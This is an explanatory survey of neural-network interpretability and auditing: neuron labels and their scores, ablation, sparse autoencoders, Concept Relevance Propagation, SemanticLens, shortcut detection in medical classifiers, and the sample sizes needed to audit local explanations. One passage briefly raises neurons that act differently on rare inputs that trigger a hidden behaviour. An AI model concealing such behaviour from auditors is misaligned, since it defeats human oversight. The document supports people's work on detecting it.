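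Network Dissection can't assign a concept that is missing from its dataset. Many newer methods avoid a fixed list by having a vision-language model describe the images that activate a neuron most. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that adding such descriptions to a list of dataset concepts raised a measure of faithfulness by 8.01% on average. Giving the model contrasting images as well improved the labels further.

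In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a method for describing neurons in language models and scoring the descriptions. One language model reads passages in which a neuron was active and writes a description of the neuron. Another model receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things, uses the same kind of score on new data.

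Whether a score is trustworthy depends on what it compares. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
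|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at a neuron's top images, as Bau and colleagues' raters did, measures recall. If the neuron responds to pets, recall does not distinguish the label "pet" from "animal". Precision does not distinguish "pet" from "dog", and only intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet" as the right label.

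Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One randomly removes half of the correct label's examples, which makes the label too narrow, and the other adds wrong examples, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the last two combine precision and recall).

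One measure that failed is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on images that fit the label and on those that don't. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show pets, five of them dogs, and the neuron outputs 1 for pets and 0 otherwise. The label "pet" scores 1, and "dog" scores 1 − 5/995, or about 0.995. CoSy, a benchmark that *LINE* (2026) describes, uses a version of this measure. It generates images from the label and compares the neuron's activations on those images and on random photographs. Generated dogs would activate the pet neuron as much as generated pets, so the two labels would tie.

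Correlation passed only on representative data. OpenAI's test sets combine the passages that activate the neuron most with random ones, a sampling method that Oikarinen and colleagues list among the practices that failed. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem with these sets. Their files begin with the five passages that activate the neuron most. On 400 neurons, a rule that used only the order of the passages reached an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which favours it, but the result still shows that a description can get a low positive score without being informative.

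### What an accurate label leaves open

Suppose a neuron in the pneumonia classifier is accurately labelled "tag". The label describes what makes the neuron respond, but not how the rest of the network uses that response. In the earlier example, the activations d + t and d − t both depend on the tag, but the tag cancels out of the score.

A label based on top examples may also miss most of a neuron's range. The neuron might activate at 10 on 20 radiographs with the tag and at 3 on 400 radiographs with a pacemaker. The top 20 images would then give no evidence that the neuron responds to pacemakers. An auditor can check for this by sampling images at several activation levels, not just the highest.

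The network may recognise the tag even if no neuron has the label "tag". The dataset may lack the concept, or the network may spread it over several neurons, as in the same example.

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of 256 neurons, replacing each neuron with a mixture of the originals. The rotated layer contained exactly the same information, and the next layer could undo the rotation, so the network's answers need not change. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. This shows that training had aligned many neurons with human concepts, since otherwise a rotation should have made little difference.

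### Switching a neuron off

Researchers use ablation to test whether a network uses a neuron. They replace the neuron's activation, usually with zero or its average, and run the network again. In the small network from earlier sections, the input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 and an output of 8. Setting h₂ to zero lowers the output to 4, so the output depended on h₂. Kauffmann and colleagues used this kind of test on CLIP. When they removed the parts that responded to text, the logo stopped causing errors.

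Ablation shows that a neuron matters, but not that it matters for the reason its label suggests. In the pneumonia example, let d be 3 and switch off the first neuron:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Intact score | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Without the tag | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The intact classifier's score is 6 with or without the tag. The ablation has a larger effect when the tag is present because it removes one of two effects that cancel in the intact network. This makes the ablated network depend on the tag, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the tag influences the original classifier's diagnosis. Swapping the tag in the intact network would prevent this mistake.

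The opposite error occurs when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons both output 1 when the tag is present, and the next layer takes the larger value. Switching off either one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters, although switching off both removes the tag's influence. Testing every pair takes far more computation, since a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and it may still miss the redundancy if more than two neurons carry the same information.

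Redundancy is common in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could search for them by meaning and switch them off as a group. Such groups can be small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find about 100 neurons that control a language model's behaviour on a grammar task.

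### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things rather than having one correct label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because so many of them are polysemantic.

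The usual explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and these directions share neurons. This works if few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a second network that turns a layer's activations x into a long list of features, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them. Each feature f has an activation

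a_f = max(0, x · e_f + c_f)

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ_f a_f u_f

The vector e_f determines what the feature responds to, and u_f is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The constants c_f and b are learned too. A common form of training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_f a_f

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features for each input. People can then label each feature as they would a neuron.

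For example, suppose one neuron responds to rib fractures and the tag, and another to pacemakers and the tag. The directions, each of length 1, are (1, 0) for fractures, (0, 1) for pacemakers and (0.71, 0.71) for the tag. An SAE can represent the activations (2, 2) as a fracture and a pacemaker, each with an activation of 2, or as a tag with an activation of 2.83. The penalty favours the tag because 2.83 is less than the combined 4 for the fracture and pacemaker. The tag is usually the right explanation if fractures and pacemakers rarely occur together, but a patient with both and no tag could produce the same activations.

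An SAE only approximates the network, and the part it fails to reconstruct may matter. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it as poor at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Transcoders, a variant, learn to reproduce what a component computes from its input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses them to replace whole components of GPT-2, and some of the transcoders have only about 10 to 20 active features per token.

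Feature labels raise the same questions as neuron labels. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a feature's description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen studied stored results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website. The passages that did not activate a feature had a set number of marks. A rule that used this number and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had the descriptions. On 500 new features, a second rule that used only the marks reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

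The descriptions can still be informative. On ordinary stretches of text without such clues, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right description, and 0.013 when it read a description of a different feature. Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. Auditors should report how well a rule that ignores the description does on the same test. They should also include a comparison with SAEs trained on models with random weights, because Chen cites studies in which these scored nearly as well as SAEs trained on real models.

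### The dispute over single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the example that introduced superposition, in which Inception-V1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. He now considers this a misreading, because nothing later in the network uses that combination. Architectural improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

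Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

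The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the two figures do not show how much each change contributed. The new figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job with offshoots. Someone who sees the connection only in hindsight might not have predicted the last response from the label "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage varies with such choices and with how far one looks into weak activations, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

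A companion paper tested predictions more directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the team reports three main results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%.
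- A model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description recovered 73% of the damage that ablation caused, as a share of what was recoverable.

The third result is the most useful for an audit because it tests whether the description captures the part of a neuron's behaviour that the model uses. The second is weaker evidence because a description that is too broad, such as "places in America" for a neuron about Colorado, could also separate most activating passages from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

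Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. In the language models they examined, each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running representation of a token. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a prompt about a password cracker and to one about a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, although the prompts alone make it look polysemantic. The neuron's automatically generated description does not mention John.

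In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two studies measure different things. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated prompts but makes a single contribution. An auditor still needs a description of a neuron's inputs to know when it will be active and a description of its output to know its effect.

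In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Critics have mainly questioned how far the Goodfire results generalise. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An auditor who wants to account for everything that affects one token therefore has about 20 times as many neurons to examine in the largest model. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert untouched in the model they tested.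 When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the share of active neurons the model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

This objection concerns sparsity, not whether each neuron has a single function. The same critics plan a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure. Anthropic's interpretability team has put less emphasis on breaking whole models into components of any kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

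testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results depend on the prompts that researchers test. Much of the purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron may have one clear job on ordinary text and another on the rare inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour, and an auditor may not know which inputs those are.

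## What does Concept Relevance Propagation add to a heatmap?

A heatmap shows where in an image the relevance fell, but not what the network responded to there. If it highlights the corner of a radiograph, an auditor can't tell whether the network responded to the letters on the hospital's tag, the brightness of the metal or the sharp edge around it. A neuron description can identify such a feature, but even an accurate label like "white letters" only describes what the neuron responds to across a dataset. The auditor still doesn't know whether that neuron affected a particular patient's score.

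*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to combine local and global explanations. CRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the neurons that contributed most to a prediction. It then computes a separate heatmap for each neuron and uses example images to illustrate the neuron.

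### A heatmap for each neuron

On its way back from the output to the pixels, LRP gives a relevance score to every neuron it passes. An ordinary heatmap adds together everything that flowed through these neurons. CRP separates the flows by choosing some neurons in a layer, setting the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero, and continuing backwards from there:

R_i←j(x | θ, S) = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_j × R_j(x | θ)

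The fraction is the same as in LRP. S is the set of chosen neurons, and δ_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The conditions θ record earlier choices, such as the class to explain or the neurons chosen in a higher layer. In layers where the user makes no choice, δ_j is always 1 and the formula is ordinary LRP.

In the small network at (3, 1), LRP-0 gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 4. CRP passes these on separately:

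| Relevance that passes through | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| h₂ only | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The ordinary score of −1 for x₂ hides two opposite contributions, 1 through h₁ and −2 through h₂. Each row also adds up to the relevance of its neuron, so a user can rank neurons by how much they contributed to the prediction.

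CRP changes only the backward pass. The network still computes its output with all its neurons, so a conditional heatmap is not the result of an ablation. In this example, the output adds h₁ and 2h₂, so switching off h₂ lowers it by 4, which equals h₂'s relevance. If further ReLUs lie between a neuron and the output, the neuron's relevance can differ from the effect of switching it off.

In image networks, CRP usually selects a whole channel, wherever in the image it is active. Computing the resulting heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass. A user can also add up each channel's relevance within one region. For the pneumonia classifier, this would show which channels contributed most at the tag's position.

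Achtibat and colleagues describe a photograph that a network classified as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the bird's head. CRP identified one channel for red spots and one for black eyes, both most relevant at the head, but the largest contribution came from a channel that responded to the dotted pattern on the body. The researchers named the channels themselves after looking at example images.

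### Choosing examples by relevance

Activation maximisation illustrates a neuron with the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which selects the images where the neuron contributed most to an output. For a channel, it ranks images by

T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

where i runs over the channel's positions in the image.

Activation maximisation and RelMax rank examples differently because relevance also depends on what later layers do with an activation. Suppose a neuron responds to white strokes and feeds directly into the class scores. On a photograph of a road, its activation is 10 and its weight for "road" is 0.1, so its relevance is 1. On a photograph of a safe with a watermark, its activation is 4 and its weight for "safe" is 1, so its relevance is 4. Activation maximisation therefore puts the road first, and RelMax puts the safe first.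 If the user computed relevance for "safe" on both photographs, RelMax would also put the road first, with a relevance of 10. An auditor who receives RelMax examples therefore needs to know which class the relevance was computed for.

Relevance can also distinguish neurons that look redundant. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons or keys. When they explained the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels into one "button" concept because they activate similarly would have hidden how the network distinguishes these devices.

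RelMax leaves out images that strongly activate a neuron without affecting the chosen output. These images may matter for a different class or after the network is retrained. An auditor who wants to know everything a neuron responds to should look at the images that activate it most as well as those RelMax selects.

### A watermark shared by several classes

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to investigate a shortcut in VGG-16, an image network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They started with one picture of a safe, in which the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They then ranked the channels, or filters, of one layer by their relevance in that band. Activation maximisation suggested that the top filters responded to white strokes, while the RelMax examples showed more specifically that the network used them for written characters.

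The team then set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. The filters helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network could also recognise safes by other features.

This is evidence about one photograph. Other filters may also have carried information about the watermark, and switching off filters that respond to white strokes could affect how the network processes the safe itself. Editing the watermark out of the picture would directly test whether the network's output depends on it.

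The next step was to search in the opposite direction, from the filter to the classes that use it. The most relevant images for filter 361 came from several classes, and many contained similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. The affected classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net", "can opener" and "safe". The network also used the filter legitimately, for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could make pumas and spider's webs harder to recognize.

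This search is useful to an auditor because it led from one known shortcut to several classes that nobody had suspected. However, the researchers confirmed these classes with CRP heatmaps, and Clark and colleagues' experiments with cats and dogs showed that LRP can highlight a watermark that the network does not use to distinguish the two animals. The classes are therefore best treated as candidates for editing tests.

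### Did people notice a black border?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people judge a model. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one of five explanation methods. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers when the border did matter, and the true negative rate is the share when it did not. Guessing would give 50% for both.

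| Explanation | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Overall accuracy was also significantly higher with CRP than with the other two methods, SHAP and ordinary LRP. Since the CRP group saw both separate heatmaps and example images, the result does not show how much each helped.

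Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than guessing. The CRP group was almost as confident, at about 76%, yet rated its explanations the least clear.

Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect. This error rate matters when shortcuts are uncommon. If the border affected one prediction in ten and people answered at the rates in the table, they would be wrong nearly three quarters of the times they blamed the border.

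The participants also knew in advance which artefact to look for. The study therefore measures how well people confirm a suspected shortcut, which Adebayo and colleagues found much easier than discovering an unknown one. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that differences in technical training may have affected the results. The study tested only two networks and one conspicuous artefact, so it can't show how well the advantage carries over to subtler shortcuts.

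### Auditing every neuron with SemanticLens

With CRP alone, a person has to look at the examples and name each neuron, which is impractical for thousands of them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated much of this work. SemanticLens relies on a second model such as CLIP, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that a picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" end up close together. An audit has four steps:

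1. **Embed the neurons.** For each neuron, collect the images that activate it most, use CRP to crop them to the relevant part, and average their embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues found that 30 images were enough for a stable average.
2. **Compare them with expectations.** Write one list of valid concepts for a class and one of spurious concepts, embed both lists, and measure how closely each neuron matches them.
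3. **Weigh the neurons.** Use CRP to compute how relevant each neuron is to predictions of that class.
4. **Test the behaviour.** Give the model images that contain the suspected spurious features and see how it responds.

The score in the second step is

a_valid = max_v [ s(v, n) − s(e, n) ]

where n is the neuron's embedding, v runs over the valid concepts, e is the embedding of an empty text, and s is the cosine similarity. A second score, a_spurious, uses the other list. For example, a neuron in the pneumonia classifier might have a similarity of 0.30 to "hospital tag", 0.22 to "cloudy lung" and 0.24 to the empty text. Its spurious score would be 0.06 and its valid score −0.02, so the audit would class it as spurious. Ideally, every relevant neuron would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious one.

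A neuron that matches neither list can be just as informative. Dreyer and colleagues examined how ResNet50v2, another ImageNet network, recognises an ox, and found that some of the relevant neurons matched none of the labels they had prepared. These neurons' example images showed an Indian person, a palm tree and a watermark, all of which tend to occur in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. An auditor can therefore look for unsuspected shortcuts by listing the relevant neurons that match no label, though a person still has to recognise what each neuron's example images have in common.

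For the behavioural test, the team generated images with an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. They compared the network's "ox" output for these images and for real photographs of oxen. With a single spurious feature, the AUC was above 0.98, so the real photograph had the higher output in more than 98% of pairs of one real and one generated image. With all three features, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the images.

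The network therefore usually separated oxen from their typical surroundings, but did so considerably less well when certain features were combined. An auditor who tested each feature alone could have concluded that none of them mattered much. The auditor would also want results for generated images of unrelated scenes before attributing the change to these features, since a network may respond differently to generated images.

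Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 more ImageNet classes against lists of valid concepts. In every class, some of the relevant neurons represented spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". These findings are based on the neurons' labels and relevance scores, which identify features to test. Measuring how much each feature changes the model's answers requires a test like the one for oxen.

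### Removing shortcuts from a melanoma detector

The team also audited a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They based the list of valid concepts on the ABCDE rule, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Some neurons matched valid signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, but others matched rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Redness and plasters were strongly relevant to the answer "other", while rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

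Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. They removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, that they had labelled as spurious. Separately, they retrained the network after deleting images with these artefacts and adding artificial artefacts at random to the rest, so that the artefacts no longer helped predict the diagnosis. Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

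Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the 40 neurons were removed, a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma cases by more than 20%. The remaining neurons must also have responded to the tint, although the audit had not labelled them as spurious.

The direction of the change is also surprising. The red-skin neuron counted towards "other", so one would expect a red tint to make that answer more likely and raise accuracy on non-melanoma cases. The relevance score for one labelled neuron did not predict how the whole network would respond to the colour change. An auditor should therefore repeat the behavioural test after any correction, even one that removes every suspicious neuron.

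### One neuron is not always one concept

CRP and SemanticLens both start from individual neurons. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several neurons may encode a concept together, but newer applications still assume that each neuron encodes one concept. For example, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to DNA sequences and treats each filter as one concept.

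Polysemantic neurons are especially hard for SemanticLens to represent because it averages the embeddings of each neuron's example images. Suppose half of a neuron's examples have the embedding (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each concept. The neuron may then match neither list well. Dreyer and colleagues found several such neurons in the version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

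One way to identify unclear neurons is to measure how similar each neuron's example images are to one another. This and the study's other measures of interpretability had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. The label of a high-scoring neuron can still be incomplete, because the score covers only the neuron's top images.

Concepts spread over several neurons can mislead in a different way. In the earlier pneumonia example, two neurons have the activations d + t and d − t, and the score is their sum, 2d. If d is 3 and the tag is present, so that t is 1, LRP-0 gives these results:

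| Relevance that passes through | Score of d (disease) | Score of t (tag) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 3 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 3 | −1 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |

The first neuron's heatmap would highlight the tag as evidence for pneumonia, although the tag has no effect on the diagnosis. CRP shows the contribution through one route, so an auditor must add up all the routes before drawing a conclusion about the output.

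The choice of LRP rule also affects every conditional heatmap. The positive-only rule, for example, hides evidence against the output. RelMax ranks images by the same relevance scores, so a different rule can change which example images it selects, and therefore what someone names the neuron.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* that CRP does not guarantee that relevance scores are comparable between neurons in different layers. They propose scaling the relevance in every layer to add up to 1.

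Xiong and colleagues also measured how channels in different layers of VGG-16 work together. They removed the channels separately and then jointly to find how much of the output depended on the combination. The sum of the channels' individual LRP scores had almost no correlation with this joint contribution (0.0005). Their own score, which follows relevance through all the chosen channels at once, had a correlation of 0.53. For clusters of channels the difference was much smaller, at 0.40 against 0.33. Ranking neurons individually can therefore miss a combination that affects the output.

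### Names supplied by people or by another model

A neuron's name is an interpretation, whether a person or a model supplies it. In SemanticLens, the auditor writes the lists of concepts and the second model matches neurons to them. If that model confuses farm carts with oxen, it may place a cart neuron on the valid list. If a concept is on neither list, someone will find it only by inspecting the unexplained neurons.

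An auditor can check a concept's name by asking several people independently to describe the concept. *ConEx* (2026), which presents another concept-based method, describes a study in which 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidate explanations, said whether they recognised each concept and described it in one or two words. The study then measured how similar the descriptions of each concept were. An auditor could do the same with CRP's example images and treat a name as doubtful if people disagree. Agreement would show that the images have an obvious theme, but not that the network uses it.

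*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tries to reproduce a model's outputs from the concepts and importance scores in an explanation, then measures the error. To check this measure, it replaces the importance scores with random ones, which should increase the error. By this standard, leading methods that find concepts automatically were not faithful. The methods tested include CRAFT, which breaks activations into recurring parts to obtain concepts. The results do not transfer directly to CRP, which uses the network's own neurons, but the same kind of test would show how much of an output a short list of CRP concepts accounts for.

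### Extending the approach to transformers

SemanticLens reported that CRP was not yet available for vision transformers, so it used a coarser method to crop the example images. AttnLRP can compute relevance for a transformer's neurons, but it does not make them easier to name. In SemanticLens's comparison, neurons were less clear in vision transformers than in ResNets.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, changed both parts of the method for CLIP, whose image encoder is a transformer. They replaced the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and LRP with a simpler relevance score:

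R_f = a_f × ∂y/∂a_f

Here a_f is the feature's activation and y is CLIP's score for how well an image matches a text. The formula estimates how much switching the feature off would lower y. The estimate is exact only if y changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. In tests, switching features off starting with the most relevant lowered CLIP's scores much faster than switching them off in random order.

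The method can also raise an alarm without a list of spurious concepts. For each class, the team recorded how relevant each feature usually was, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They flagged a feature on a new image if

(R_f − μ) / σ > 3

Manual inspection of the flagged cases revealed over 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Others involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, or misleading visual correlations. The alarm depends on the reference images, so if most training pictures of a class contain the same tag, high relevance for the tag is normal and will not raise an alarm.

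In another test, the researchers trained a melanoma classifier on the outputs of a CLIP model for skin images. Two features for red or pink backgrounds contributed to the answer "non-melanoma". Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanoma cases from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other cases from 68.1% to 82.8%. This time, accuracy changed in the direction the relevance scores suggested. After the team retrained the classifier while randomly varying the red feature, adding red lowered accuracy on melanoma cases by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

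As is common with SAEs, most of the features the team examined had low clarity scores, although the strongly active ones tended to be clearer. The experiments cover only the end of CLIP's image encoder, so they may miss shortcuts that are easier to recognise in earlier layers.

### Tests in medicine

Relevance scores for neurons can help find shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. SpRAy may scatter such a shortcut over several groups. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) clustered the explanations of a skin cancer network in two ways. Clustering ordinary heatmaps revealed artefacts with a fixed position, such as the black circle that a microscope leaves around a lesion. Clustering by the relevance of channels in a hidden layer depended less on position and revealed more complex patterns.

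*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compared CRP with TCAV on a network that labels endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. TCAV showed a significant effect for polyps but not for medical instruments, which seemed reasonable because instruments appear in both kinds of image. However, when the researchers grouped the normal images by the relevance scores of the network's neurons, they concluded that the network recognised these images partly by the endoscope's insertion tube.

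Both results could be correct, because TCAV tested instruments as a general concept, while the groups pointed to one particular instrument. An auditor could paste insertion tubes into abnormal images to see whether the answers change, using other objects of the same size as a control. This study is not fully independent evidence, because several of CRP's developers took part in it, as they did in most of the work on SemanticLens and CLIP.

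Five experienced gastroenterologists also assessed the explanations. Three viewed the CRP heatmaps negatively and two positively, while Grad-CAM received three positive ratings, one mixed and one negative. Several found that CRP gave too much information to use during a procedure. One preferred Grad-CAM for finding an abnormality and CRP for working out what kind it was.

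## Can an auditor check explanations supplied by the company under audit?

An auditor often has to rely on explanations computed by the audited company. The company has an interest in the result, and explanations can look reassuring without being true of the model. If the supplier of the pneumonia classifier sends heatmaps that highlight the lungs and not the hospital's tag, the auditor needs a way to check whether they are accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this check requires.

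### A region and a simple rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around the input and a simple rule that should give the same answers as the model inside that region. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it refuses everyone who earns between €20,000 and €30,000 and has missed at least two payments. The income and payment limits define the region, and the rule is always to refuse. Anchors produces explanations of this kind. Gradients and LIME, which fits a linear formula near one input, also fit the definition, but they leave the region implicit. SHAP does not fit it, because it is unclear which region or rule its Shapley values correspond to.

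The local loss of an explanation is the share of real cases in its region for which the rule gives the wrong answer:

L(x) = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R)

If the lender approved 4 of 40 other applicants in the region, the estimated local loss is 0.1. The auditor then chooses a threshold γ and asks how many explanations reach it. This share is the explainability loss:

L_γ = P(L(x) ≥ γ)

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because an average local loss of 0.1 could mean either that every explanation is wrong for a tenth of its region or that a tenth of the explanations are wrong throughout their regions.

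The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. This is less than query access, because the auditor cannot choose the inputs. The auditor is in a similar position to a consumer group that collects decision letters from rejected applicants.

### How many cases the auditor needs

The answer depends mainly on the size of the regions. Let λ be the share of all real cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits the sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this auditor needs at most

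1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases, where ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimate and ε₁ is the relative error allowed in the threshold. With γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, that is about 25,000 cases if λ is 0.1, and 2.5 million if λ is 0.001.

No cleverer auditor can do much better in general. Let ε be the larger of the two permitted errors. For any auditor and almost any distribution of cases, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

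c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the upper bound does.

In the worst case, an auditor with only a few cases per region cannot make up for this by combining evidence from thousands of regions. The proof uses models for which a few cases per region reveal nothing about how good the explanations are. An auditor may need fewer cases for a particular lender than in the worst case, but cannot know that in advance.

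### Why there is rarely a second case to compare

Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose each explanation covers half the range of every feature, and the features are independent and evenly spread. With two features, the region contains a quarter of all cases. Each further feature halves that share, and the number of cases an auditor can expect to find there falls with it:

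| Features | Share of cases in the region | Expected number among one million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | 0.0009 |

With 30 features, even a million decisions would almost certainly not include a second case in a given region. The auditor could then compare the rule only with the decision it came with, so any rule that gives the same decision would pass.

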